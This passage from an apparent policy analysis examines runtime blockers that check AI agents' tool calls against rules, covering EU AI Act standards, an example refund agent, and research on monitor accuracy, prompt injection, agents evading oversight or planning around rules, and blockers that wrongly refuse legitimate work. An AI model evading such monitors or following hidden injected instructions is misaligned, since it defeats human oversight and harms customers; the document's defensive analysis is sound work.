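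| Document | Subject | Relevance to a blocker | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Procedures for testing and changing it | Cited October 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Whether it is a suitable control for a hazard | In development |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Records of what it blocked and allowed | In development |
| prEN 18229-2 | Transparency | Instructions on its limits | In development |
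| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | Approval steps and the stop function | In development |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Limiting what an attacked model can do | Sent to public enquiry May 2026 |

The third column is inferred from the drafts' subjects, since most of the drafts are confidential. The risk management draft may matter most, because it could affect when a provider may add a blocker instead of removing the hazard. In December 2025, the working group was still reviewing more than 400 requests to reconsider points in that draft, according to ETUC.

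Robustness is harder to trace. At that time JTC 21 planned to cover logging, transparency and human oversight in prEN 18229-1, and accuracy and robustness in prEN 18229-2. By July 2026 logging, transparency and human oversight each had a separate part, but Portail Qualité listed no European draft with robustness in its title, although the Commission's request still includes it. This gap is important for blockers because Article 15(4), which mentions fail-safe plans, is the provision of the Act they fit best.

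International standards do not fill this gap. The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers the robustness of neural networks, and a third part, on statistical methods, was out for ballot in December 2025. Such methods assess the guarded network but do not establish whether a separate blocker would catch its errors. ISO/IEC TS 22440, on functional safety and AI, is closer to the subject, but it too would give no presumption of conformity unless the Commission cited a European version.

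### What the cybersecurity draft covers

CEN-CENELEC's draft cybersecurity standard, *prEN 18282*, went to enquiry on 7 May 2026, and its catalogue entry lists a forecast publication date of 12 January 2027. EN 18286 took about three months from adoption to citation. At that pace, the Commission could cite prEN 18282 in April 2027, more than seven months before the requirements apply to recruitment systems. But publication may be later than forecast, because the Commission found in late 2025 that an earlier version needed a series of improvements, and the drafters had to rewrite it extensively.

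The draft covers poisoned training data, poisoned models, inputs designed to cause mistakes, attacks on confidentiality, and flaws in the model. For each, it has clauses on how to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control the problem. The "control" clause for model poisoning deals with limiting the impact, and a blocker fits naturally under that clause. The testing clauses cover assumptions about what the attacker knows, red-team tests (in which testers play the attacker) and acceptance criteria.

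The draft standard prEN 18282 does not cover the conventional security of servers, software and networks. If an attacker stole the password to the recruitment company's mail server and sent rejections directly, they would bypass the blocker without touching the model, and a presumption based on the standard would not cover that weakness. Complete mediation depends heavily on ordinary measures such as passwords and access rights, so the provider needs other evidence for it.

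If a technique is not reasonably attainable, the draft lets providers use alternative measures if they justify them in the technical documentation. This is sensible in a young field, but an authority may then have to judge a provider's reasons case by case, even when the provider has followed the standard.

### Common specifications and the technical file

If the standards bodies do not deliver suitable standards in time, Article 41 of the Act allows the Commission to adopt its own technical requirements, called common specifications. A system that follows them is also presumed to meet the requirements they cover. A provider that does not follow them must justify that its own solution is at least equivalent.

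The European Commission said in February 2026 that it was not planning any common specifications under the AI Act. It would reconsider if the finished standards failed its assessment, and might meanwhile issue guidance to fill the gaps. Guidance could tell a provider what the Commission expects of a blocker, but following it would not create a presumption of conformity that an authority would have to rebut.

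Without standards or common specifications, the provider has to justify the blocker in the technical file. It can use established methods, such as the analysis of common-cause failures in IEC 61508. These make the argument easier for an assessor to follow, but the provider still bears the burden of proof.

Providers of biometric systems need a notified body, however good their documentation, unless they can apply harmonised standards or common specifications. If the missing standards become available before December 2027, providers may regain the choice of assessing their systems themselves.

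### Machinery standards

Machine builders have had cited standards for safety controls for years. The European Commission's *Summary of references of harmonised standards published in the Official Journal* (2024) lists the standards cited under the Machinery Directive.

Suppose a learned controller moves a robot arm, and a conventional blocker cuts the motor's power when someone steps through a light curtain. EN ISO 13849-1 grades such a function from performance level a to e. Level d corresponds to between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour. A builder who follows the standard can be presumed to meet the requirements on control systems that it covers, without explaining how the learned controller chooses its movements.

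The light curtain also has to be far enough from the arm. If the arm takes half a second to stop, a person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 0.8 metres in that time. With the curtain only 0.5 metres away, she could reach the arm while it was still moving, even if the blocker worked reliably. Another standard, EN ISO 13855, covers this calculation, and the builder needs both standards.

The Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. It adds a requirement that a control system with self-evolving behaviour must not make the machine act beyond its defined task and movement space, which comes close to describing a blocker. EN ISO 13849-1 specifies how reliable a safety function must be, but an engineer still has to define that task and space. The builder should check whether the Commission has cited the standard under the new regulation, and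 for which requirements. If the blocker itself relies on self-evolving machine learning to perform a safety function, the regulation requires outside assessment, so builders have a reason to avoid such learning in the blocker.

Under the 2026 amendment by the European Parliament and Council, the AI Act's requirements apply to machinery only through machinery law, so the robot builder mainly needs standards cited under that law. The recruitment company could use the methods in EN ISO 13849-1 to analyse its blocker, but this would give it no presumption of conformity under the AI Act.

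### The code of practice for general-purpose models

The Commission has also endorsed a voluntary code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI models, such as the language models behind chatbots. Under the Act, developers can rely on the code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is available. The code's safety chapter lists filtering a model's inputs and outputs as a possible safeguard, so a blocker may form part of a developer's evidence.

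Following the code gives no presumption of conformity, because the code is not a harmonised standard and never went through a standards body. European Parliament Research notes that, as of October 2026, the Commission had not requested standards for these models.

The code also concerns the duties of the model's developer. If the recruitment company builds its ranking on a model whose developer has signed the code, the company still has to show that its own system meets Articles 9 to 15.

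### Should the standards specify blockers?

The Commission's criteria give one reason to write blockers into the standards. Two test laboratories could easily disagree about whether a system has "appropriate control measures". They would agree more easily if a standard required a blocker to let through at most one prohibited action in 1,000, at 95 per cent confidence. Either laboratory could test this by attempting about 3,000 prohibited actions and passing the blocker only if it stopped them all. Small companies would also know what to build, as European trading firms do from their list of compulsory controls.

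On the other side, EU product law leaves the technical solution to the maker, and the AI standards must cover very different uses. The recruitment company would have to pay for a compulsory blocker that would not correct a biased ranking, and it might neglect the training data. A detailed design could also become outdated within a few years. Companies may treat a listed control as sufficient, as Knight Capital's compliance staff did when they checked that the existing controls worked without asking what they missed.

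The figure of 3,000 attempts is also less objective than it looks, because it supports a failure rate only for attempts like those in the test, and an attacker looks for a method that nobody has tried. A standard would have to specify where the attempts come from and what the attacker knows, which is presumably why prEN 18282 has a clause on attacker knowledge.

A better solution would be to let the provider decide whether to use a blocker, but specify how to test one if the provider relies on it. The American rule on emergency braking is similar: it requires tests for both missed and needless braking but doesn't prescribe a software design. Such a clause would be testable and wouldn't force blockers on systems where they achieve little. It would also expose a blocker that passes its security tests by refusing almost everything.

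### The Ombudsman's inquiry into standard-setting

The people who write such tests help decide when authorities must bear the burden of proof. In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman that the drafting of the standards was not transparent and that a few large companies dominated it. The group wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and wanted consultants to disclose their clients.

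The European Commission replied that it did not hold the experts' affiliations, since the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. It cited a survey in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. It also argued that the work needs people from industry, who have the technical knowledge and will use the standards. The survey is some evidence against industry domination, but it does not show who wrote the clauses or whom the independent consultants work for.

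The two sides also disagreed about the law. In 2016 the EU's Court of Justice treated harmonised standards as part of EU law, and in 2024 it found an overriding public interest in access to them. The Commission accepts that these rulings cover cited standards, but not drafts, minutes or experts' contributions, which have no legal effect. A company can comment on a draft during the enquiry, but may therefore never learn why the committee dropped a clause on fail-safe behaviour.

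The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration (European Ombudsman case record, 2026). But she asked the Commission for more openness about how the standards bodies develop AI standards, as her office announced two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (European Ombudsman, 2026). Her requests do not bind the Commission, and the citation of EN 18286 remains in force.

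## An AI agent whose tool calls pass through a blocker

Providers do not yet have a harmonised standard for testing an AI agent's blocker. The published evidence comes from researchers and from companies that sell such blockers, and many of their tests use customer-service agents much like the shop's refund agent. Suppose the shop has now given that agent three tools, for reading customer accounts, issuing refunds and sending emails.

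### From a customer's message to a log entry

A customer writes that her 350-euro coffee machine arrived broken and asks for a refund. The agent's language model responds with text, part of which follows a fixed format: issue_refund(order 4417, 350 euros). Before any money moves, software outside the model turns this into a typed tool call, in which the order number and the amount are separate values of a known kind.

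| Step | The 350-euro refund | Log entry |
|---|---|---|
| Typed call | The software confirms that the order number and amount have the right format | Tool, values, time |
| Facts | The blocker looks up order 4417: 350 euros paid, nothing refunded | Each fact and its source |
| Rule check | The amount is no more than she paid, but exceeds 200 euros | Result and version of each rule |
| Approval | An employee looks at the order and her photo of the damage, and approves | Who decided, when, and what they saw |
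| Execution | The payment component checks the order again and pays | Payment reference or error |

The second check of the order matters because a colleague may have refunded it while the request was waiting. In the design by Rhodes and Kang, only the component that executes actions holds the credentials to change anything, so the model has no other way to pay. Each log entry also contains a digital fingerprint of the one before it, which exposes later alterations. In *VeriWeave Govern*, Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya (2026) use a similar chain but warn that someone who controls the whole log could rewrite all of it. The shop should therefore keep a copy of the latest fingerprint elsewhere.

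The conversation transcript cannot replace this log. *PolicyGuard* (2026) describes a blocker that deletes the agent's blocked proposal from the conversation, so an investigator with only the transcript would not know that the agent had proposed the action.

Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, distinguish a checkpoint, where the workflow always pauses for a person, from an escalation, where the agent decides to ask. The 200-euro rule works like a checkpoint because the agent cannot choose whether it applies. An assessor can test it with a few tool calls, whereas an escalation is only as reliable as the model's judgement of its own limits. Safin and Balta also separate actions that are easy to undo from those that aren't. The shop could let its agent draft any email and hold it only before sending.

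### Three rules

The refund rule needs only the proposed call and the order record:

```
before issue_refund(order, amount):
    if amount > paid(order) - refunded(order): block
    if amount > 200: hold for approval
```

A rule on marketing emails depends on what happened earlier:

```
before send_email(customer, type = marketing):
    find the customer's latest recorded choice on marketing
    if there is none, or it is "no": block
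```

This rule adapts one from *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (Kahani, Barati and Addae, 2026), which turns four principles of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) into checks on the sequence of events in a conversation. In the paper's example, a customer writes that he agreed yesterday to receive marketing. The blocker still stops the email, because only the shop's consent form can record consent. As printed, however, the formula checks only whether the customer consented at some earlier point, so it would let the shop keep emailing him after he withdrew his consent, which the GDPR allows him to do at any time. The rule above checks his latest choice instead.

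The GDPR also limits personal data to what is necessary for the purpose. A rule for this looks just as simple:

```
necessary[refund] = {name, email, order number}

before read_account(customer, fields, purpose):
    if any field is not in necessary[purpose]: block
```

The code is trivial, but the list in its top line is a legal judgement. The shop needs a delivery address to trace a lost parcel, but perhaps not to refund a broken machine. It might want a date of birth to detect fraud, but a data protection authority might disagree that this is necessary. The blocker can prove that the agent kept to the list, but not that the list is right. The shop also has to assign a purpose to each tool in advance, as Kahani and colleagues do, or the agent could obtain more data by naming a different purpose.

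Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, generalise rules on sequences. Each rule is a function of the agent's identity, its actions so far, the action it proposes and a record shared by all the organisation's agents. The function returns the probability π that the action breaks the rule, and the blocker combines the rules into one score:

v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…(1 − πₙ)

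If twenty rules each return 5 per cent, v is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. A shop that blocks anything above 50 per cent would stop the action even though each rule's score is low. The formula treats the rules as independent, but several may respond to the same feature of an action. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge that large rule sets can block too much in this way, and that current scores express how serious a concern is rather than a measured probability. Yes-or-no rules like the three above avoid the problem.

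### Prompts, permission and authority

The shop could have written all three rules into the agent's prompt. Nannini and colleagues argue that a prompt instruction is not a security control, because the model may misread it or follow a contrary instruction hidden in an email. If training rewarded the model for evading oversight, it might also do so even when the prompt clearly forbids it. They conclude that the limit has to be in the interface between the model and its tools, as with the earlier read-only email agent. They derive this from the AI Act's requirements on cybersecurity and human oversight, not from a decision by an authority.

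Tests in *NOMOS* support the argument. An agent on a simulated airline's service desk had the airline's policy in its prompt, but 66.3 per cent of its calls that would change data broke the policy. That agent used an open-weight model with 26 billion parameters. With a larger open-weight model, Llama-3.3-70B, the figure was 86.9 per cent. The strongest current models may follow prompts much better, but the shop would have to measure that again for each new model.

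A prompt can still reduce how often the blocker has to act. Like the ordinary control system in a process plant, it deserves some credit for this but should not be the last safeguard.

Nannini and colleagues also distinguish permission, which concerns whether the system blocks disallowed actions, from authority, which concerns whether the right person makes an informed decision about an important action before it happens. If any employee can approve the 350-euro refund by clicking on a pop-up, the shop has enforced a permission, but the log doesn't show that the employee had the power to decide or looked at the photo. Nannini and colleagues claim that no existing blocker adjusts human oversight to the risk of each action, as they think the Act requires of agents. Their reading may be too demanding, since they also note that the Act requires a person to be able to intervene only where appropriate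 and proportionate.

### Catches, wrongful blocks and delay

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) lets users write rules with a trigger, a condition and a response. One example rule requires the user to confirm any money transfer to someone outside the family. Wang and colleagues tested such rules on an agent that writes and runs code, and on a household robot. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues built a blocker that also checks supporting documents, such as an approved change request, and sends an action to a person if a required document is missing. Kaptein and colleagues report no experiments.

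| Blocker and test | Harmful actions | Harmless actions | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, 750 risky coding instructions | Flagged 333 of the 422 programs that the agent tried to run | The authors judged 58 of the 333 harmless | Milliseconds |
| Wang and colleagues, household robot | Stopped all hazardous tasks | Completion of safe tasks fell from 58.6 to 54.3 per cent | Milliseconds |
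| Kahani and colleagues, 400 attacks and 100 harmless conversations for each of four agents | Stopped all with perfect data labels; missed up to 12 per cent when each label had a 10 per cent chance of going missing | No wrongful blocks with perfect labels; up to 16 per cent with spurious labels at the same rate | 1.8 microseconds (median) |
| Mohsenzadegan and colleagues, 60,000 synthetic requests | Let none through | In a separate test, sent 30 of 80 permissible actions to a person | About 10 milliseconds |
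| *NOMOS*, simulated airline | Share of data-changing calls that broke the policy fell from 66.3 to 2.6 per cent | Task success did not fall | Microseconds |
| *NOMOS*, simulated bank under attack | Successful attacks fell from 46.5 per cent to none | Completion of ordinary tasks fell from 79.2 to 70.8 per cent | Microseconds |

Delay is not much of an obstacle to using rules to block tool calls. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), which ran 1,968 airline and retail trials for each model, likewise found that enforcement changed average running time by less than 7 per cent.

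The perfect scores are weaker evidence than they look. With perfect labels, Kahani and colleagues' blocker catches every violation by construction, because the test looks for the same events as the rules. When each label had a 50 per cent chance of going missing, the blocker missed up to 60 per cent of disclosures made after a customer had asked for erasure. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues generated their synthetic requests with an answer key that follows the same logic as their blocker. Wang and colleagues wrote their rules from descriptions of the risks in the test. *Soteria* (2026), which combines verified plans with enforcement, corrected wrongly encoded rules and added missing ones during an audit of its results. Such corrections are good engineering, but the final score is then weaker evidence about rules that nobody has yet checked against results. An assessor should ask whether the provider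 froze the rules before the test, and whether someone else wrote the test cases.

Headline percentages also depend on which cases researchers count. Wang and colleagues report stopping over 90 per cent of unsafe code, but the figure across all categories is 333 out of 422, or 79 per cent. It rises to 91 per cent without two categories in which the agent's programs did not contain the requested flaw. The rules flagged three of the 25 programs in the category for side-channel weaknesses, which leak secrets indirectly.

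The results in *NOMOS* depend on how one reads the airline's policy, which requires the customer to confirm each change. On the strict reading, every change needs its own confirmation, the violation rate without the blocker is 66.3 per cent, and the blocker reduces violations 26-fold. If one confirmation can cover a batch of changes, the rate without the blocker is 36.8 per cent and the reduction is 14-fold. Since the same conversations produce both rates, a provider that reports a violation rate should state which reading it used.

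Faulty rules can also stop legitimate work. When a language model translated the airline's policy into rules for *NOMOS*, it turned "authenticate the user before any action" into a rule that blocked every tool, including the two that authenticate users, so no conversation could proceed. The system checks each rule against the tool definitions, and it repaired or rejected 37 per cent of the candidate rules for the airline this way. This check can't detect a rule that is well formed but wrong. One such rule, in a domain used for development, refused 95.9 per cent of the calls to one tool in conversations that had otherwise succeeded. The developers found it by replaying recorded conversations through the blocker, and the shop could do the same with last month's refunds before switching its rules on.

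Blocking does not always reduce performance. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) added a rule-based blocker to the same kind of airline test, in which the booking system does not enforce its own cancellation rules. The blocker refused 33 calls, including 14 ineligible cancellations. The share of tasks completed correctly rose by 15 percentage points, and the share with a wrongful action fell by 19 points.

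Generic monitors, whose rules aren't written for a particular service, do much worse. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) reports a study in which they flagged about 70 per cent of attacks but also 29.3 per cent of harmless runs. Suppose the shop handles 100,000 requests, of which 100 are attacks. Such a monitor would flag 70 attacks and about 29,300 harmless requests. Only about one flag in 420 would be genuine, so employees who had to review them all would soon stop reading them.

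### Rules or a second model as judge

Some conditions, such as whether a complaint is genuine, can't be written as a rule. A provider can instead ask a second language model to read the conversation and decide whether the action may go ahead, as *PolicyGuard* does for calls that change data. *NOMOS* rebuilt that design and found that simulations took 74 per cent longer on average. It also reports that the design's quality declines when the provider replaces the judging model, so the provider would need to repeat its tests after each replacement.

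*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) tested how well model judges recognise violations after the event. The study ran 2,160 simulated airline and retail conversations, and two people labelled 120 of them. In 11 of the 120, the agent had made a change that the policy did not allow, such as cancelling an ineligible booking. A small model acting as judge passed all 11, and passed at least 10 when it could read the full transcript. The conversations ended politely, which the judge apparently counted as success. The strongest judge passed six of the 11. When it also received the policy, it caught all 11 but marked most of the conversations that the agent had handled correctly as failures.

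The small judge repeated its verdict 98.2 per cent of the time. A provider could therefore show an assessor that the judge is very consistent, even though it misses nearly every violation of this kind.

A simple rule caught all 11 by comparing whether the task called for a change with whether the agent made one. This is to be expected, because those two facts also define the violation. The rule caught 24 of the 53 conversations in which the annotators thought the agent had wrongly made or withheld a change, and the judges caught between six and nine. The rule needs to know in advance whether each request should lead to a change. A benchmark supplies that answer, but a shop would have to work it out for each type of request.

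Im also used a small model to verify the agent's changes before they were made. Even the strictest version, which blocked a change if the agent could not correct it in two attempts, did not significantly reduce forbidden changes. In the cases Im traced, the verifier rejected valid requests because the summary it received left out the order's status and the customer's authentication. As with the checkers in cars, the quality of the information limited what the blocker could do.

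Mohsenzadegan and colleagues found the opposite ranking. They wrote 150 cases based on EU and Austrian law, and two people independently labelled each action as one to allow, deny or send for review. Their rule-based blocker sent for review 30 actions that both people would have allowed. A language model, Gemma 4 31B, did this once, and also sent for review three actions that it should have denied. Neither let through any of the 70 actions that the people would not have allowed, but with 70 cases the true rate of such errors could still be about 4 per cent.

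The type of case probably explains much of the difference. The legal cases presented the relevant facts in an orderly form, and the two annotators agreed on all 150. Im's judges had to find the facts in long conversations. The two human annotators of those conversations agreed on policy compliance in only 74 per cent of cases after a second round, so the judges had no clear standard to meet.

Rules have an advantage as evidence because an assessor can rerun the same rule on the facts in a log entry and get the same answer. A model's verdict may change with wording, model version or transcript length, so the assessor has to rely on error rates from a sample. The shop could still use a model judge for complaints that look false, as long as the judge can only add holds, not lift blocks. A mistaken judge would then waste an employee's time but could not release a payment that the rules forbid.

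### Harm through permitted actions

In the simulated bank, *NOMOS* stopped every payment to the attacker's account. But in eight of 288 attacks, the agent sent the money to someone the customer had paid before, which the policy allows. The attacker gained nothing, but the customer had not asked for the payment. A tighter rule would risk refusing more legitimate payments. The current rule already refuses one legitimate bill because the payee's account number appears only in the bill.

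The shop's agent can also harm a customer through a permitted email, for example by wrongly telling her that she has no right to a refund. *NOMOS* checks tool calls and leaves the content of messages to other controls. A blocker also cannot act on a refund that the agent should have proposed but did not. The shop would need to sample closed complaints to find out how often that happens.

An agent could also reach a forbidden result through steps that are each acceptable. Kaptein and colleagues consider deliberate planning around the rules unlikely in current agents, but they call that assumption fragile for an agent with long-term memory and access to its own scores. Limits on totals help when harm adds up, as with small refunds, but not when the harm lies in the meaning of an action.

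### Tables that match laws to components

Several of these works link their components to legal provisions. Kaptein and colleagues go through the AI Act article by article. For example, they present their log as meeting the duty to record events, and a pause for approval as directly implementing human oversight. Two of the three authors work for Kyvvu, which is developing such a product.

Their sample rules show why an assessor has to examine more than the table of articles. One rule blocks an external action by a high-risk agent if no human approval appears earlier in the sequence. Read literally, this rule would treat an employee's approval of one harmless email as approval of every later email and refund in that task. Another rule, which they cite in support of robustness, requires a check for personal data before the agent uses such data. It confirms that a check took place, but not that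 the check covered the right data or found anything. The shop could fix the approval rule by tying each approval to one exact call, but the table would not change.

Such tables are useful as an index to a technical file, but they record their authors' reading of the law, and an authority would still have to examine the particular product and its use. Kahani and colleagues describe their rules as one reasonable reading of the GDPR. When they had a language model compare 251 violations with the regulation's text, its judgements matched their test in 99 per cent of cases on data minimisation but only 71 per cent on consent. The data minimisation attacks involved requests for obviously excessive data, such as government ID numbers. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues state that their system does not decide whether an organisation complies with the law.

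None of these three groups reports that an authority has accepted or refused its blocker as evidence of compliance. According to Nannini and colleagues, the European Commission's AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents by early 2026, and the Commission's help desk for the Act described its views on them as "only preliminary". The Commission's May 2026 draft guidelines discuss agentic systems, but they concern which systems count as high-risk.

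## What the cases require of a blocker and how each requirement is verified

Regulators in other industries already ask for much of the evidence that a blocker on an AI agent would need. Their demands differ:

| Regime | What the blocker must do | Who assesses it | Its legal weight | What else the maker or operator must show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process plants in Britain | Shut down the plant as reliably as the risk analysis requires | Functional safety assessors, then HSE inspectors | Evidence, with IEC 61511 recognised as good practice | All further measures that are reasonably practicable |
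| Automated cars | Nothing prescribed, though makers often use one to veto unsafe paths | An approval authority in the EU; the maker in the US | Evidence in a safety case | Recognition of hazards, driving tests, a safety management system |
| Emergency braking | Brake in some tests and not in others | An approval authority in the EU; the maker in the US, with later checks by NHTSA | Required by law in the EU, and from 2029 in the US unless the rule changes | Compliance with the other vehicle safety rules |
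| Aircraft with run-time assurance | Keep the aircraft inside a safe boundary | EASA or the FAA, project by project | Evidence; neither agency appears to have formally accepted F3269 | A fallback for every permitted flight condition |
| Insulin pumps | Limit or suspend doses in a way the maker chooses | FDA; a notified body in the EU | Evidence of a risk control | Clinical data, user studies, sensor performance |
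| Securities trading | Reject orders that break set limits | The firm every year; regulators, often after a loss | Required by law | Suitable limits, supervision, annual reviews |
| Machinery in the EU | Stop dangerous movement with a stated reliability | Usually the maker | Presumption of conformity for what a cited standard covers | Safe distances and the other machinery requirements |
| High-risk AI in the EU | Nothing prescribed | Usually the provider; a notified body for some products | Evidence in the technical file | Data quality, accuracy, human oversight, cybersecurity |

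Together, these regimes require ten things of a blocker: a rule that matches the legal duty, coverage, complete mediation, correctness, independence, a short enough reaction time, a safe fallback, few wrongful blocks, protection against change, and upkeep after release. Each needs its own kind of evidence. The examples below mostly use the shop's agent, which needs an employee's approval to refund more than 200 euros.

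### A rule that matches the legal duty

The shop needs a record that links each rule to the legal provision behind it and lists the provisions that have no rule. This record would show that no rule protects a customer's right to a refund. To test a rule, the shop could give 100 past cases to two lawyers who have not seen the rule, ask which actions the law allows, and compare their answers with the blocker's. If the lawyers disagree with each other about 15 cases, the shop learns which kinds of case to send to a person.

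The words in a rule also have to match events in the software. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) discusses a rule against sending messages after reading a file. That rule works only if "send" includes every way of sending a message, some of which may lie deep in the system. For the shop, "refund" has to include vouchers, price corrections and replacement goods. An assessor can ask which tools the shop counted as refunds and why it left others out.

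### What a blocker can enforce by stopping an action

Some duties cannot become rules of this kind, however carefully lawyers word them. Schneider proved that a blocker that can only watch a program and stop it (an "execution monitor") can enforce only safety properties. In this mathematical sense, a safety property requires that a bad event, such as an unapproved 350-euro refund, never happens. Any run that breaks the property does so within a finite number of steps, and nothing that follows can undo it.

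"Every customer who is owed a refund eventually gets it" is not a safety property, because the shop could always still pay later, so a breach never becomes final. A 14-day deadline would make a breach final, but this kind of blocker still could not enforce the duty, because the deadline can pass while the agent is stopped. Schneider makes this point about a maximum waiting time for a shared computer. The shop needs another control, such as an alert to staff on day ten.

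A fairness requirement can apply to a rate across many people. For example, a recruitment system may have to shortlist equally qualified women and men at the same rate. If each application is one run, no single run can break this requirement, because a fair system also rejects some women. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, call a requirement on a whole set of runs a hyperproperty. They give the similar example of average response time over all runs of a system. Whether one slow response is acceptable depends on all the others.

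The provider could instead treat the whole series of decisions as one run, as Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, do. They represent each decision as a coin toss x with the value 0 or 1, and one of their measures of fairness is the average after t decisions:

φ = (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₜ)/t

Suppose the provider wants women to receive half the interview places in the long run. If they have received 30 of the first 100, the provider can still correct the share by giving them the next 40, which would bring it to 70 out of 140. The long-run requirement is therefore not a safety property. A stricter rule, that the share must stay between 40 and 60 per cent from the hundredth place onwards, is a safety property because a breach cannot be undone. But a blocker that can only stop actions would have to halt recruitment whenever the next place would take the share out of that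 range.

The share in one series also does not establish how the system treats comparable applicants in general. That is a statistical property, and *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (2025) points out that the simple automata used in most runtime checks cannot measure it.

Blockers that can alter actions can enforce more requirements. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) proved that a blocker able to suppress and insert actions can enforce every reasonable safety property and some requirements that are not safety properties. For example, a charge can wait, so if the shop's agent charges a customer before it books the delivery, the blocker could hold the charge until the booking exists and then release both.

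Cano and colleagues describe a simple blocker that overwrites decisions. For the interviews, it would give the next place to a woman whenever the share of women was at or below the target, and to a man otherwise. This would keep the share close to 50 per cent whatever the ranking model did. But because the blocker ignores qualifications and chooses by sex, it could break discrimination law even though it is provably fair by this measure.

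Researchers have also tried less rigid designs, called shields. According to *Energy Shields for Fairness* (2026), earlier shields made a sequence of decisions fair with certainty at fixed intervals. The paper's new shields achieve fairness with high probability in the short term and guarantee it in the limit, as the number of decisions grows indefinitely. An authority that examines one year's decisions can check only the short-term property.

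### Coverage

Gaps in the rules can easily matter more than faults in the software. Suppose an agent proposes a million actions, of which one in 1,000 is harmful. The rules describe 95 per cent of the harmful actions, and the blocker misses one in 1,000 of those it should catch:

- harmful actions: 1,000
- harmful actions that no rule describes: 50
- harmful actions that a rule describes but the blocker misses: 950 × 0.001 ≈ 1

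Undescribed harmful actions outnumber the rest by about 50 to 1. Making the software ten times more reliable would therefore reduce the total only from 51 harmful actions to 50, while raising coverage to 99 per cent would reduce it to 11.

A test that takes its cases from the rules cannot reveal this gap. The shop has to collect harmful actions from sources independent of the rules, such as complaints, fraud reports and a workshop with experienced staff, and count how many the rules would have stopped. Reading a random sample of the actions that the blocker allowed is less efficient. With 51 harmful actions in a million, a reviewer who reads 1,000 has only about a 5 per cent chance of finding any. Concentrating on large sums, repeat refunds and customers who later complained makes more sense. Harm that nobody noticed will still be missing, so an assessor should treat any coverage figure as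 optimistic.

### Complete mediation and protection against tampering

Passing every action through one check is an old idea in computer security. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) dealt with US Air Force computers that would hold classified files while also serving users without clearance, any of whom might write a hostile program. It proposed a "reference monitor" that would check every attempt to use a file, program or device against a list of what that user was authorised to do. The monitor had to be tamper-proof, run every time, and be small enough to analyse and test completely.

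GCOS III, an operating system of the time, did not meet these conditions. The hardware confined each user's program to its own memory, but it did not apply this check to most of the operating system code that ran on the user's behalf. The operating system could not serve as the reference monitor either, because it and its supporting software contained 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, too many to analyse fully.

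Anderson also required any program that may skip the check to be tamper-proof and small enough to verify, because it becomes part of the security mechanism. If the shop's accounting software can issue refunds directly and the agent can send it instructions, the accounting software belongs in the assessment. A language model that judges the agent's actions would fail the size condition, because nobody can analyse or test it completely.

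To verify complete mediation, the shop can list every account and key that can move money, show that the agent can't access any of them, and attempt each route from the agent's environment. It can also compare the payment provider's records with the blocker's log. If the provider lists 4,212 refunds in a month and the log lists 4,209, then either three refunds bypassed the blocker or the log is incomplete. The comparison takes little work, and the shop can repeat it every month.

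To check whether the agent can tamper with its controls, a tester can use the agent's permissions to try to change the rules, the log and the order records. The order records are easy to forget, but an agent that can change the recorded price paid from 35 to 350 euros can refund too much without touching the blocker.

### Testing for correctness

Some tests should target likely mistakes, such as refunds of exactly 200 and 200.01 euros, negative amounts and other currencies. To support a claim about the miss rate, the shop also needs random tests. If the blocker misses a share p of demands, the probability that it passes n independent demands without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives the 95 per cent upper bound:

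p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended the formula to surgeons who had seen no complications in a series of operations. To bound the miss rate at one in 1,000, the shop needs about 3,000 demands without a miss.

A blocker that misses one demand in 2,000, half the permitted rate, still has only a 22 per cent chance of passing this test of 3,000 demands without a miss. The shop could instead plan for a few misses. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) considers a maker who expects half the permitted failure rate. By its formula, the shop would need about 7,700 tests to place the whole 95 per cent interval below one in 1,000, and should expect about four misses among them. The approximation is rough with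 so few misses. Whichever plan it chooses, the shop has to report every series of tests, because an inadequate blocker will eventually pass if its maker keeps testing it.

The bound also depends on tests that represent real use. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) defines this strictly as generating each test case with the same probability that it occurs in operation. Existing test sets often have a different mix of cases. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* notes that labelling those sets more precisely is easier than developing new representative data.

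Independence is just as easy to lose. If the shop produces 3,000 messages by rewording 30 complaints 100 times each, it may have little more than 30 independent tests, which would support a bound of only about 10 per cent. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) gives a theorem for checking how robust a reliability claim is to doubts about independence.

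The same formula works for coverage. If the shop collects 60 representative harmful actions without reference to its rules, and the rules describe all 60, it can claim at least 95 per cent coverage with 95 per cent confidence. Claiming 99.9 per cent coverage with the same confidence would take 3,000 such actions, which few shops will have.

### What formal proof adds

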